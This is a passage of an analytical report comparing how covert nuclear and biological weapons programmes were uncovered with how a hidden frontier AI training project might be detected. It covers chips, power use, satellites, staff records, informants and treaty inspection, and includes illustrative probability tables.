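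Further confirmation came mostly from people. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme the same year. The best physical evidence concerned the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In a 1994 article in *Science*, 15 years after the deaths, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. They had to interview the victims' families to map these locations, so even this evidence depended partly on testimony.

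### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq tried to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that the Manhattan Project had used. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. Atoms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, are slightly lighter than the rest, so their paths curve more tightly and they land in a separate collector. The process is inefficient and uses a lot of electricity, but most of the parts are ordinary industrial equipment that was hard to block with export controls.

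Physics Today (1992) identifies Tarmiya and a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat as the sites Iraq intended for industrial-scale uranium enrichment. The only power figure in these accounts comes from a weak source, *Does Iraq have the bomb?* in the campaign newspaper Green Left. Citing UN inspectors, it says the main site would have needed 200 megawatts, but it places that site at Badush, so the figure is only a rough guide. The Institute for Science and International Security describes an enrichment programme expected to yield large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

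Before the 1991 Gulf War, satellites had not revealed that Iraq's calutron plants were for enriching uranium. When the bombing began that January, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the campaign. Inspectors later found more than 20. Green Left argued that satellites would have noticed the power supply and heat of a large calutron programme, but only a small part of the machinery planned for Tarmiya was running when the bombing began, so the site would have produced much less heat than a finished plant.

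The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, visited Iraq throughout its secret nuclear weapons programme. It inspected the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium in November 1990 and found nothing wrong. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq later admitted that it had planned to divert that uranium to a bomb after the inspection.

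After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector told American officials about Iraq's calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. One inspector, in recollections published by the American government laboratory PNNL, says his team chose Tarmiya for an early visit because it had heavy machinery and a large electricity supply. Both accounts can be true, since the power supply made the site worth visiting and the defector could explain what it was for. In late June, satellite images led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq had moved equipment. Iraqi guards kept them out, but days later the inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from another site. Iraq declared the enrichment programme on 7 July.

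Iraq denied that it had been trying to build a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that a defector's tip led inspectors to the building and room in Baghdad that held the nuclear documents. In August 1995 another defector, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then invited the IAEA to collect information that it said he had withheld. An IAEA report from that year says the new material revealed a crash programme that Iraq had begun after invading Kuwait. Inspectors had worked in the country for four years without learning about it.

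A human clue to Iraq's calutron programme may have existed much earlier. A physicist writes on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website that in 1979, while working at CERN, the European physics laboratory, he learned facts relevant to the programme's origin. If so, the clue did not lead anyone to the Tarmiya site in the next 12 years.

### The Khan network and Iran

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. From about 1987, he and his associates also sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network had a few dozen known members and almost no factories of its own. It relied on middlemen and ordinary engineering firms, including a Malaysian manufacturer that said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

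Dutch officials suspected Khan as early as 1975. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest him, so it could watch him. If that is right, investigators identified the central figure about a decade before he began selling abroad. American and British intelligence penetrated the network around 2000. One of their sources was apparently Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production at the Malaysian factory and later said publicly that he had worked with the CIA. In October 2003 officials stopped a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

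Libya renounced its weapons programmes two months after the seizure and handed over equipment and documents that exposed the network in detail. American officials gave the seizure much of the credit for Libya's decision, but Libya had already approached Britain in March, seven months before the seizure. Either way, the seized parts and Libya's own records confirmed what the informants had reported.

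Iran used Khan's designs at Natanz, where it began building underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges around 2000. An Iranian dissident group announced in August 2002 that the site existed, and most accounts credit the group with discovering it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. An American research group soon identified the site on commercial satellite images, and inspectors visited it in February 2003.

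Inspectors' samples showed that Iran had falsely denied enriching uranium. They found particles of enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had delayed the sampling and renovated the building. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. The most highly enriched particles suggested for a while that Iran had done something worse, but they turned out to come mainly from Pakistan, on second-hand parts that Iran had bought through Khan's network.

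Fordow was a much smaller plant, built inside a mountain with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and the American, French and British leaders announced it four days later. Baker cites a report that Iran informed the IAEA only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant. American officials said at the time that they had been watching it for years. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that the British had learned of it from Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister whom Iran had executed that January. In a recording broadcast by the BBC, Akbari said he had confessed under torture to things he had not done.

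### Al Kibar

American intelligence officials said in an April 2008 briefing that they had known of nuclear contacts between Syria and North Korea since the late 1990s. By 2006 they had spotted a large building near the Euphrates on satellite images, but they could not tell what it was because the structure hid the features that normally identify a reactor, including its cooling system.

Photographs taken inside a building in Syria confirmed that it contained a reactor under construction, which resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer. *Der Spiegel* placed the theft in a London hotel in late 2006, while *The New Yorker* placed it in Vienna in March 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007.

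American officials had high confidence that the building in Syria was a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. IAEA inspectors reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage, and still found uranium particles. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

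### Tip-offs and confirmations

| Programme | People and plant | Tip-off | Confirmation | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 485,000 people in total; plant comparable to the car industry | Soviet agent, 1941; missing papers, 1942 | More agents, documents and small samples | Almost none from Moscow; about three years from the public |
| Biopreparat | Over 30,000 people; many sites with civilian uses | Defector, 1989, after years of suspicion | Site visits, a second defector and an official admission, 1991–92 | About 15 years |
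| Iraq's calutrons | Staff number uncertain; large plants with heavy power supplies | Defector, 1991, and interest in Tarmiya's power supply | Satellite images, photographs of parts, documents | About 9 years |
| Khan network | A few dozen known members; ordinary workshops | Insider and other intelligence, about 2000 | Seized shipment and Libyan records, 2003–04 | About 13 years from rival services; 16 from the public |
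| Natanz | Staff not public; halls for 50,000 centrifuges | Dissidents or American intelligence, 2002 | Satellite images, visits and particles, 2002–03 | About 2 years |
| Fordow | Staff not public; room for 3,000 centrifuges | Western intelligence, reportedly including a spy | Iran's letter and an inspection, 2009 | Up to about 3 years |
| Al Kibar | Staff not public; one reactor building | Reports of North Korean contacts, then satellite images | Stolen photographs, 2007; particles, 2008 | About 6 years |

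Informants provided all or much of the tip-off in the first four cases, and probably at Natanz and Fordow too, though those accounts are disputed. No case depended on staff records alone. Flyorov's deduction came closest, but Moscow already had a better source. Informants were therefore much more useful than public records about specialists, which is consistent with how hard it is to identify a covert team from publications and job moves.

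Physical evidence provided most of the confirmation for the calutrons, the Khan network, Natanz and Fordow, but not in three other cases. At Al Kibar, satellite images helped to raise the suspicion, and an official's own photographs confirmed it. Even experts who went inside Biopreparat's buildings could not tell from them whether it was a weapons programme. The Soviet Union checked one spy's reports on the Manhattan Project against another's.

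The record probably contains some bias. A government that has a spy inside a programme may credit a satellite or a dissident group to protect that person, in which case the record understates how much human sources contributed. It might also credit an unnamed source to hide that it can read another country's messages. The seven cases in the table are also not independent, because Natanz and Fordow belonged to the same government and Khan's network supplied Iran.

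Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In none of them did it find the sites mainly through its normal procedures. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the war. Intelligence agencies use satellites, intercepted messages and trade records as well as spies, and they seldom say which of these came first, so it is easy to assume wrongly that a tip came from a person.

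### The programmes nobody found

The table contains only discovered programmes. Suppose states have run 20 secret programmes, and informants exposed six, physical evidence exposed four and nobody found the other ten. A historian would see only the ten known cases and correctly calculate that informants exposed 60% of them. But informants would have exposed only 30% of all the programmes, and physical evidence only 20%.

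The known cases can show which kind of evidence tended to come first, but not how often either kind works, because they exclude programmes that were never discovered. If those were mostly small programmes with loyal staff, both kinds of evidence would be less likely to reveal the next small programme than the table suggests.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. States that succeed in building a bomb usually want others to know, for deterrence and prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa's president did so in 1993, when he announced that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. Both reasons seem weaker for AI. A secret bomb can't deter other states, but an AI system that writes software or breaks into networks may be more valuable if rivals don't know it exists.

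### What inspectors changed after Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly did accounting. A nuclear plant reports its stock of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check whether the figures balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors can't measure everything, so they sample. If a state had removed material from 10% of its containers, inspectors who measured 22 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the affected containers (1 − 0.9²²). The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under this system, though Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so that they never carried out.

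The weakness of IAEA inspections was that a state could leave a whole plant out of the accounts it gave the agency. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the IAEA was checking their declared ones. The inspection system was never designed to find such facilities, and some of its negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would do that.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led governments to change the inspection rules. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their existing safeguards agreements. It requires them to report more of the supply chain, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The agency then checks five kinds of evidence against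 one another.

- Material accounts still show whether declared stocks balance.
- Environmental samples can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories measure the uranium in single particles. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 20% must have come from enrichment.
- Satellite images, which the agency began to use in the 1990s, show new buildings and sites that a state has not declared.
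- Trade records can contradict an explanation. Baker describes how Syria told inspectors that it had bought a material to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, while the shipping documents said it was for filtering acid.
- Published science can reveal work that a state forgot or chose not to report. In 2004 the IAEA noticed papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that pointed to undeclared experiments. Egypt then acknowledged them, and the agency found no sign of a weapons programme.

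The Egyptian case is the best example of a tip-off from specialists' public records. The researchers had published under their own names, which the staff of a covert project would not do.

Combining sources of evidence helps because they fail for different reasons. An inspector who sees a suspicious building can ask what the state imported for it, take samples inside and look up what its scientists used to work on. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that detection improved in steps, each after a failure. The failure to detect Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network and Libya's programme led investigators to combine trade, shipping and network data.

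The Additional Protocol, the stronger inspection system, has a good record but has faced few tests. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying it. Inspectors did find unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, at least some of them after tips from other governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency is slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear work. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force. Baker concludes that intelligence tips remain irreplaceable for finding suspect sites.

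### How far the comparison carries

Nuclear inspectors' greatest advantage is that they can detect particles of processed uranium, which cling to surfaces for years and have few innocent explanations. Inspectors found such particles at a site in Tehran that had been renovated and at one in Syria that had been demolished. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Once the data are gone, the chips and the building may hold no trace of secret training, so an inspector who arrives late at a data centre may find nothing to sample.

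AI chips also have many civilian uses, which makes Biopreparat a closer parallel than a nuclear programme in one respect. Highly enriched uranium in a country that denies having any is close to proof of a violation. Thousands of legitimate businesses use fermenters and AI chips, so finding them barely changes the odds that a site is covert. A covert site differs from these businesses in its purpose, and in the Soviet case the most useful evidence of purpose came from Pasechnik and Alibek.

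Biopreparat is a poor guide to how visible an AI project's hardware would be, however, because a biological weapons laboratory needs about as much power as any other laboratory. A centrifuge plant that could produce material for one bomb a year needs only about 100 kilowatts, a thousandth of the demand of a 100-megawatt AI site. Rivals who could not detect a small centrifuge hall have a much better chance of detecting a frontier cluster, and thermal images may help them tell whether the cluster is running.

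Iraq's main calutron plant would have used as much electricity as a large AI data centre, by Green Left's rough figure, yet analysts with images from the world's best satellites failed to identify its purpose. Images are now sharper and more frequent, and analysts know what a data centre looks like, whereas nobody in the 1980s was looking for a technology that the United States had abandoned decades earlier. But analysts would also have to check many more data centres than there were large unexplained plants in Iraq.

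The supply chain gives a clearer reason to expect hardware to be easier to detect. Uranium comes from many countries, and the old accounting rules did not cover mines, so the IAEA had no reliable total to compare with declared stocks. Nearly all frontier chips come from a few factories, where Baker suggests inspectors could install monitoring equipment and give every chip an identity number. Under a treaty that required this, inspectors would start with better records than nuclear inspectors have ever had, although those records would not cover chips sold before they began.

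A covert AI project may be harder to detect through its staff than past weapons programmes were, because it could employ far fewer people. The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat each had tens of thousands of workers who could have informed a rival, while a covert AI team might have 300 researchers and some technicians. Insiders can also stay silent for years. The defector who told American officials about Iraq's calutrons did so only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the experts that a nuclear programme needs. If it does the same for AI research, future projects will have even fewer people who could reveal them.

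Time may be the most important difference between these programmes and a covert AI project. Natanz was one of the quicker discoveries, and it still took about two years. That was soon enough because Iran had not finished building the plant and needed several more years to enrich much uranium there. A large AI data centre can take less than two years to build, so an equally slow discovery would come after training had begun.

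## One hypothetical project, compared on both kinds of evidence

Suppose a government has a covert frontier AI project with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 500 specialists, and a rival government is looking for it. The chips cost about $3.4 billion at the H100's release price and make up less than 0.7% of the world's AI compute in January 2026. Several of the numbers below are guesses.

### What 100,000 chips can do

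Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If performance per watt improved 1.6-fold a year, the same compute would need about 32 megawatts after three years (130 ÷ 1.6³). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower improvement of 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, measured for whole installations including cooling. At that rate it would need 54 megawatts. Both figures are well above 10 megawatts, the level below which satellites start to miss data centres. A project would also have to buy newer chips to get this saving, because its original H100s would still draw 130 megawatts after three years.

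The time the project needs to train a model depends on how many arithmetic operations the training takes:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the whole cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A tenth of the cluster would take about 290 days.

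A run of 10²⁶ operations is large even for a leading company. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In a month, the covert project could therefore use as much compute as most of those models each took to train.

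That would not be enough to equal the models themselves, because a developer must first work out how to train them. Researchers do this largely by trial and error, training many smaller models and comparing the results. Kaplan's figures show how much the method matters. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan noted that large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can greatly improve capabilities without changing the pretraining loss.

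Large training runs therefore compete for chips with experiments and with serving customers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and says it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of them for three months on one run. The article also includes an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went on running models for users. A covert project has no customers, so it could use 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a 290-day training run and the rest for experiments.

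Even so, the project would be small by current standards. Colossus 2 alone has eleven times as much compute. An observer who can find 100,000 H100-equivalents should find most serious attempts to keep up with the leading companies, since those would need more compute.

### Scoring hardware and staff

The table scores the project's hardware and staff on the four criteria set out at the start. Staff have two columns because the records specialists leave and the information they give are very different kinds of evidence. The scores are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

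| Criterion | Hardware | Staff records | Informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| Distinguishability | Fair | Weak | Strong |
| Attribution | Weak | Fair | Strong |
| Timing | Strong | Weak | Unpredictable |

Hardware leaves the strongest evidence. The site needs extensive cooling equipment, and a multibillion-dollar purchase can be large enough to show up in national trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is close to the cost of the project's chips, though the totals do not show who bought the servers or what was in them. The absence of 500 specialists from conference papers could go unnoticed, and although any of them could become an informant, it is possible that none would.

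Hardware scores lower on distinguishability because covert and commercial data centres have the same cooling towers. Staff records score lower still, because so many researchers stop publishing for innocent reasons. An engineer who turns informant can explain that the building is for training a secret model, but the rival must judge whether the engineer is telling the truth, so informants score "strong" rather than "perfect".

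A photograph is the weakest evidence of who is behind the project, because it may not even show who owns the building. Staff records can help once investigators have a few names, because past employers and co-authors suggest what kind of work those people do. An informant may know who funds and directs the project.

Construction can begin up to two years before the chips start running, which gives the rival time to notice the site. Staff records provide evidence slowly, since it may take a year or two to be confident that someone has stopped publishing. An informant could reveal the project while it is still a plan or ten years after it has finished.

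The value of early warning depends on what the rival is trying to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits on a single training run in four proposed agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵. Proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set it at 10²⁷. The next table shows how soon a hidden cluster could reach each limit, again assuming 40% utilisation.

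| Limit on one run | With 100,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290 days | 8 years |

Under the two stricter limits, a thermal image showing that the site is running would arrive too late to prevent a violation, so the rival would have to find the chips or the building site first. Under the looser limit, the rival could still act on evidence that arrived months after the machines started.

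### Adding the signals together

A rival would use every method it had. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them detects the project is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one method succeeds is often written 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that method i succeeds and ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. The product is the chance that every method fails.

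The following chances are illustrative and cover the project's first three years. "Detection" here means a tip-off that the rival takes seriously, not proof.

| Method | Chance | Reason for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chip purchases | 25% | Epoch AI's estimate of how much chip smuggling comes to light |
| Satellite and thermal images | 50% | A large site, but one that the owner tries to disguise |
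| Electricity records | 20% | A foreign rival may be unable to get them |
| Staff records | 10% | Too many innocent people look the same |
| Informants | 30% | Close to the highest rate in Grimes's leak model |

The three hardware methods together have a 70% chance of detecting the project (1 − 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8), compared with 37% for the two staff methods (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). All five together have an 81% chance, which would fall to 73% without informants or 62% without images.

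In this example, hardware is more likely to reveal the project, mainly because the chance of detection through informants is only 30%. If it were 67%, staff and hardware would be equal. By the leak formula used earlier, that would require an intelligence service to recruit about one of the project's 500 staff every two years. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which service is looking. One with good access to the country's AI specialists might recruit that many, but one with no agents there probably would not.

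The total of 81% is also too high if the methods tend to fail together. For example, the chance that at least one of images and electricity records succeeds is 60% if the two are independent. But if electricity records reveal only sites that images have already revealed, the chance stays at 50%.

The project's security could affect all five methods at once. Suppose it is equally likely to be lax or tight, and each method works much better when security is lax. The next table keeps every average the same as before.

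| Method | Lax security | Tight security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chip purchases | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Satellite and thermal images | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Electricity records | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Staff records | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Informants | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one method | 97% | 42% | 69% |

The overall chance of detection falls from 81% to 69%, even though no method has become worse on average. If all five methods find nothing and the project does exist, there is a 95% chance that its security is tight. Further searches with the same methods would then be less likely than average to find it.

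A new detection method is therefore most useful when it fails for different reasons from the others. Putting the computers underground would hide them from satellites but would not stop a technician from talking, so an informant network might add more than a better satellite camera, even if each had the same chance of detecting the project on its own.

False alarms accumulate as detections do. If three hardware methods each wrongly flag 1% of innocent sites, and their errors are independent, about 3% of innocent sites will be flagged at least once. In a region with 1,000 innocent sites, that is about 30 false leads, compared with 10 from a single method. The rival can reduce the number by investigating only sites flagged by at least two methods, but it will then miss covert sites flagged by only one.

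### A project one-tenth the size

A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents and 50 specialists would be much harder to find. If its chips were H100s, they would draw about 13 megawatts, only just above the size that satellites detect reliably. The project would need about 21 megawatts with Huawei's chips, as installed at Horinger, but less than 9 with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. At this size, the choice of chip can determine whether a satellite search is likely to succeed.

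The smaller project would also achieve less. It would have to use all its chips for 290 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, leaving none for experiments. It would more plausibly pose a threat by testing new methods for a larger project, or by violating a treaty with a low compute limit.

If each purchase and each person gives the rival a separate opportunity to detect the project, having a tenth as many opportunities reduces the chance of tracing the chips from 25% to about 3%, and the chance of finding an informant from 30% to about 3.5%. The chance that staff records reveal the project falls to 1%. The chances of detection from images and electricity records depend less regularly on the size of the site. If they are 20% and 5%, the results are as follows.

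| Project | Hardware methods | Staff methods | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, 500 specialists | 70% | 37% | 81% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, 50 specialists | 26% | 4.5% | 29% |

These results assume that the methods are independent, as in the first calculation. They suggest that shrinking a project weakens staff evidence more than hardware evidence, but only while the site is still recognisable in satellite images. If efficient chips cut the chance of detection from images to 5%, the total chance from hardware evidence would fall to 12%.

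The calculation may also underestimate the chance that a small team produces an informant. In a project of 500, perhaps 50 people would know its full purpose. A team of 50 might contain just as many, because there would be little point in hiding the purpose from people who sit together. If most useful reports come from fully informed staff, the two projects would be about equally likely to produce one. However, a government can vet and watch 50 people much more closely than 500.

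### A project inside a declared company

A government could instead hide the project inside a well-known national AI company. The company bought its chips openly, its data centres are on public maps, and it employs thousands of specialists who rarely publish. Neither the hardware nor the staff looks unusual, so the methods in the tables above would not detect the project.

A secret project using 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up about 9% of a site the size of Colossus 2, which could fall within the normal variation in the site's load. Data centres usually run below full capacity, so an outsider measuring heat or electricity could not tell whether extra load came from a secret project or an increase in ordinary use.

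The company's internal records are more promising. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, which someone would have to assign to a budget. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which inspectors might reasonably doubt. Companies can also classify their compute by purpose. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so for one week in July 2026 and found that 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work. An auditor with access to the underlying logs could ask how the rest was used.

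Without such access, the rival would have to rely on people. If the project is inside a company, employees who don't work on it could also be informants. The engineers who allocate computing time may notice that a large block of chips is never available, and colleagues may notice that a team has moved behind a locked door. They might not know what the team is doing, but they could tell an inspector which logs to request.

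A treaty could make the hardware easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every chip is in a monitored data centre, where inspectors use cameras, network and power measurements, and reruns of declared jobs. They expect this system to keep working even if the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, because it monitors each chip individually. If 9% of the jobs in a company's logs were false entries hiding a secret project, inspectors who reran 30 randomly chosen jobs would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.91³⁰). Inspectors could not use this method on a project in an undeclared building, because they would have no log to sample.

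The sampling calculation holds only if the logs cover every chip and a false job fails the test. A host government might try to keep chips out of the logs or help false jobs pass. Still, a project inside a declared company is probably the hardest of the three to detect from outside and the easiest once inspectors can enter.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*AI 2040*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, comes with the most detailed public estimate of how large a covert project could be. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. They make AI research public and open their data centres to each other's inspectors. The group recommends this course without predicting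 that governments will take it, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did.

A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion below AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post about questions for further research. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and diverts the compute competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies the group recommends.

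In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so these percentages equal about 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000. Even the bottom of the range would supply two projects of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, and American officials might strongly suspect a diversion without having it. According to a reply to the reader, the median does not yet allow for detection. The estimate therefore covers how many chips China might obtain, not whether the United States would later find the site where they were running.

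Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the group expects that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and governments would find the rest through sales records. Public researchers are not close to that figure. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of chips without a known owner to around a million, still about 5% of the world's total. Nobody has tried to reach 98.5%, but it may be achievable because governments could demand records that researchers cannot see.

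The estimate covers chips, not specialists. One way the AI Futures Project's detection plans involve people is through lie detectors, which it hopes AI will make much more reliable. It lists them with privacy-preserving audits as "AI Silver Bullet" technologies worth developing faster. In the scenario, such technologies eventually make both governments very confident that no covert project exists. Reliable lie detectors would make covert projects much easier to detect through people, since inspectors could ask officials about them directly. But they do not exist yet, and a government hiding a project could refuse to let its officials be tested.

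### How much a shortage of chips would slow the project

The AI Futures Project is less worried by a small covert project than one might expect from the number of missing chips, because it expects a shortage of compute to slow research severely. Its best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve their successors) six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

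If each further tenfold reduction had the same effect, the delays would multiply:

| Reduction in research compute | Slowdown, best guess | Range using 3.5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6 times | 3.5–8 times |
| 100-fold | 36 times | 12–64 times |
| 1,000-fold | 216 times | 43–512 times |

About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as many, which implies a slowdown by a factor of about 62. An explosion that took an open project two months would take this one about ten years. That is consistent with the group's conclusion, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a covert project would need more than a decade. But if the slowdown were at the low end of the range, a factor of about 18, the project would need only three years.

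The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. They say they are unsure about the slowdown mainly because they are unsure how fast AI software is improving today.

Some critics think the estimate makes covert projects look too weak. The reader who quoted the 0.1% to 1.4% range compared the median project with human brains. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the project's 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match the raw processing of about 1.5 million brains. That is considerable compute, but nobody knows how to turn it into 1.5 million researchers, and the estimate for one brain is speculative. One reply was that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not, so the agreement is designed to let legal projects progress by adding chips while strictly limiting new algorithms. The reader then asked what would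 prevent a covert project from rediscovering methods that other developers had agreed not to use, a question the reply had not addressed.

Tom Davidson, another critic, calls those additional chips "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly redirect a huge stock of legal compute to the research the agreement had restricted. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting chips instead of algorithms would avoid this problem and be easier to enforce. But a covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would then matter more because its legal competitors would have fewer chips.

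Algorism, a project that promotes ethical commitments for people and AI systems, raises a different objection in an essay. The scenario considers a secret Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail. Algorism argues that someone would still have to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip records was an accounting error or the first sign of such a programme, and officials who had staked their careers on the agreement might prefer the innocent explanation. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats a detected signal as a detected project, including the ones above.

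### Better algorithms and more sites

According to RAND, algorithmic progress has been equivalent to about tripling the number of chips each year. At that rate, a result that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 11,000 in two years. The power needed would fall from 130 megawatts to about 6 if chips also became 1.6 times as efficient each year, or to about 8 if they became 1.34 times as efficient each year. Either way, within two years a site with today's capabilities would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

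A project that wanted to keep up with the leading companies would face the opposite trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needed by the ten leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that continued, and the project kept its present size relative to the leaders, it would need about 1,000 megawatts in three years. Hardware therefore becomes harder to detect if the rival is worried about a fixed level of capability, but easier if the rival is worried about a project that stays near a moving frontier. A treaty that halted progress would fix the frontier, so hardware detection would become less effective the longer the treaty lasted. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade computers can train dangerous AI, countries could no longer make an agreement that doesn't depend on trust.

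The same progress makes specialists a more useful source of evidence. RAND points out that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A rival that learned how a covert team had reduced its need for chips would also know how small a site to look for.

Spreading the work over many sites has mixed effects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that send less data between chips to let developers use smaller facilities and even consumer hardware. But, as in the earlier example of twenty clusters, every additional site gives the rival another opportunity. If one large site has a 50% chance of detection, splitting the project lowers the risk only when the chance for each small site is below this break-even point:

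break-even chance per site = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^(1/number of sites)

| Number of sites | Power of each site | Break-even chance per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 MW | 50% |
| 10 | 13 MW | 6.7% |
| 20 | 6.5 MW | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1.3 MW | 0.7% |

A disguised 13-megawatt site probably has more than a 6.7% chance of detection, so ten sites may be riskier than one. A hundred sites could well be safer, since each would look like a hospital or supermarket from above. This again assumes that detecting one site doesn't make detecting the others more likely.

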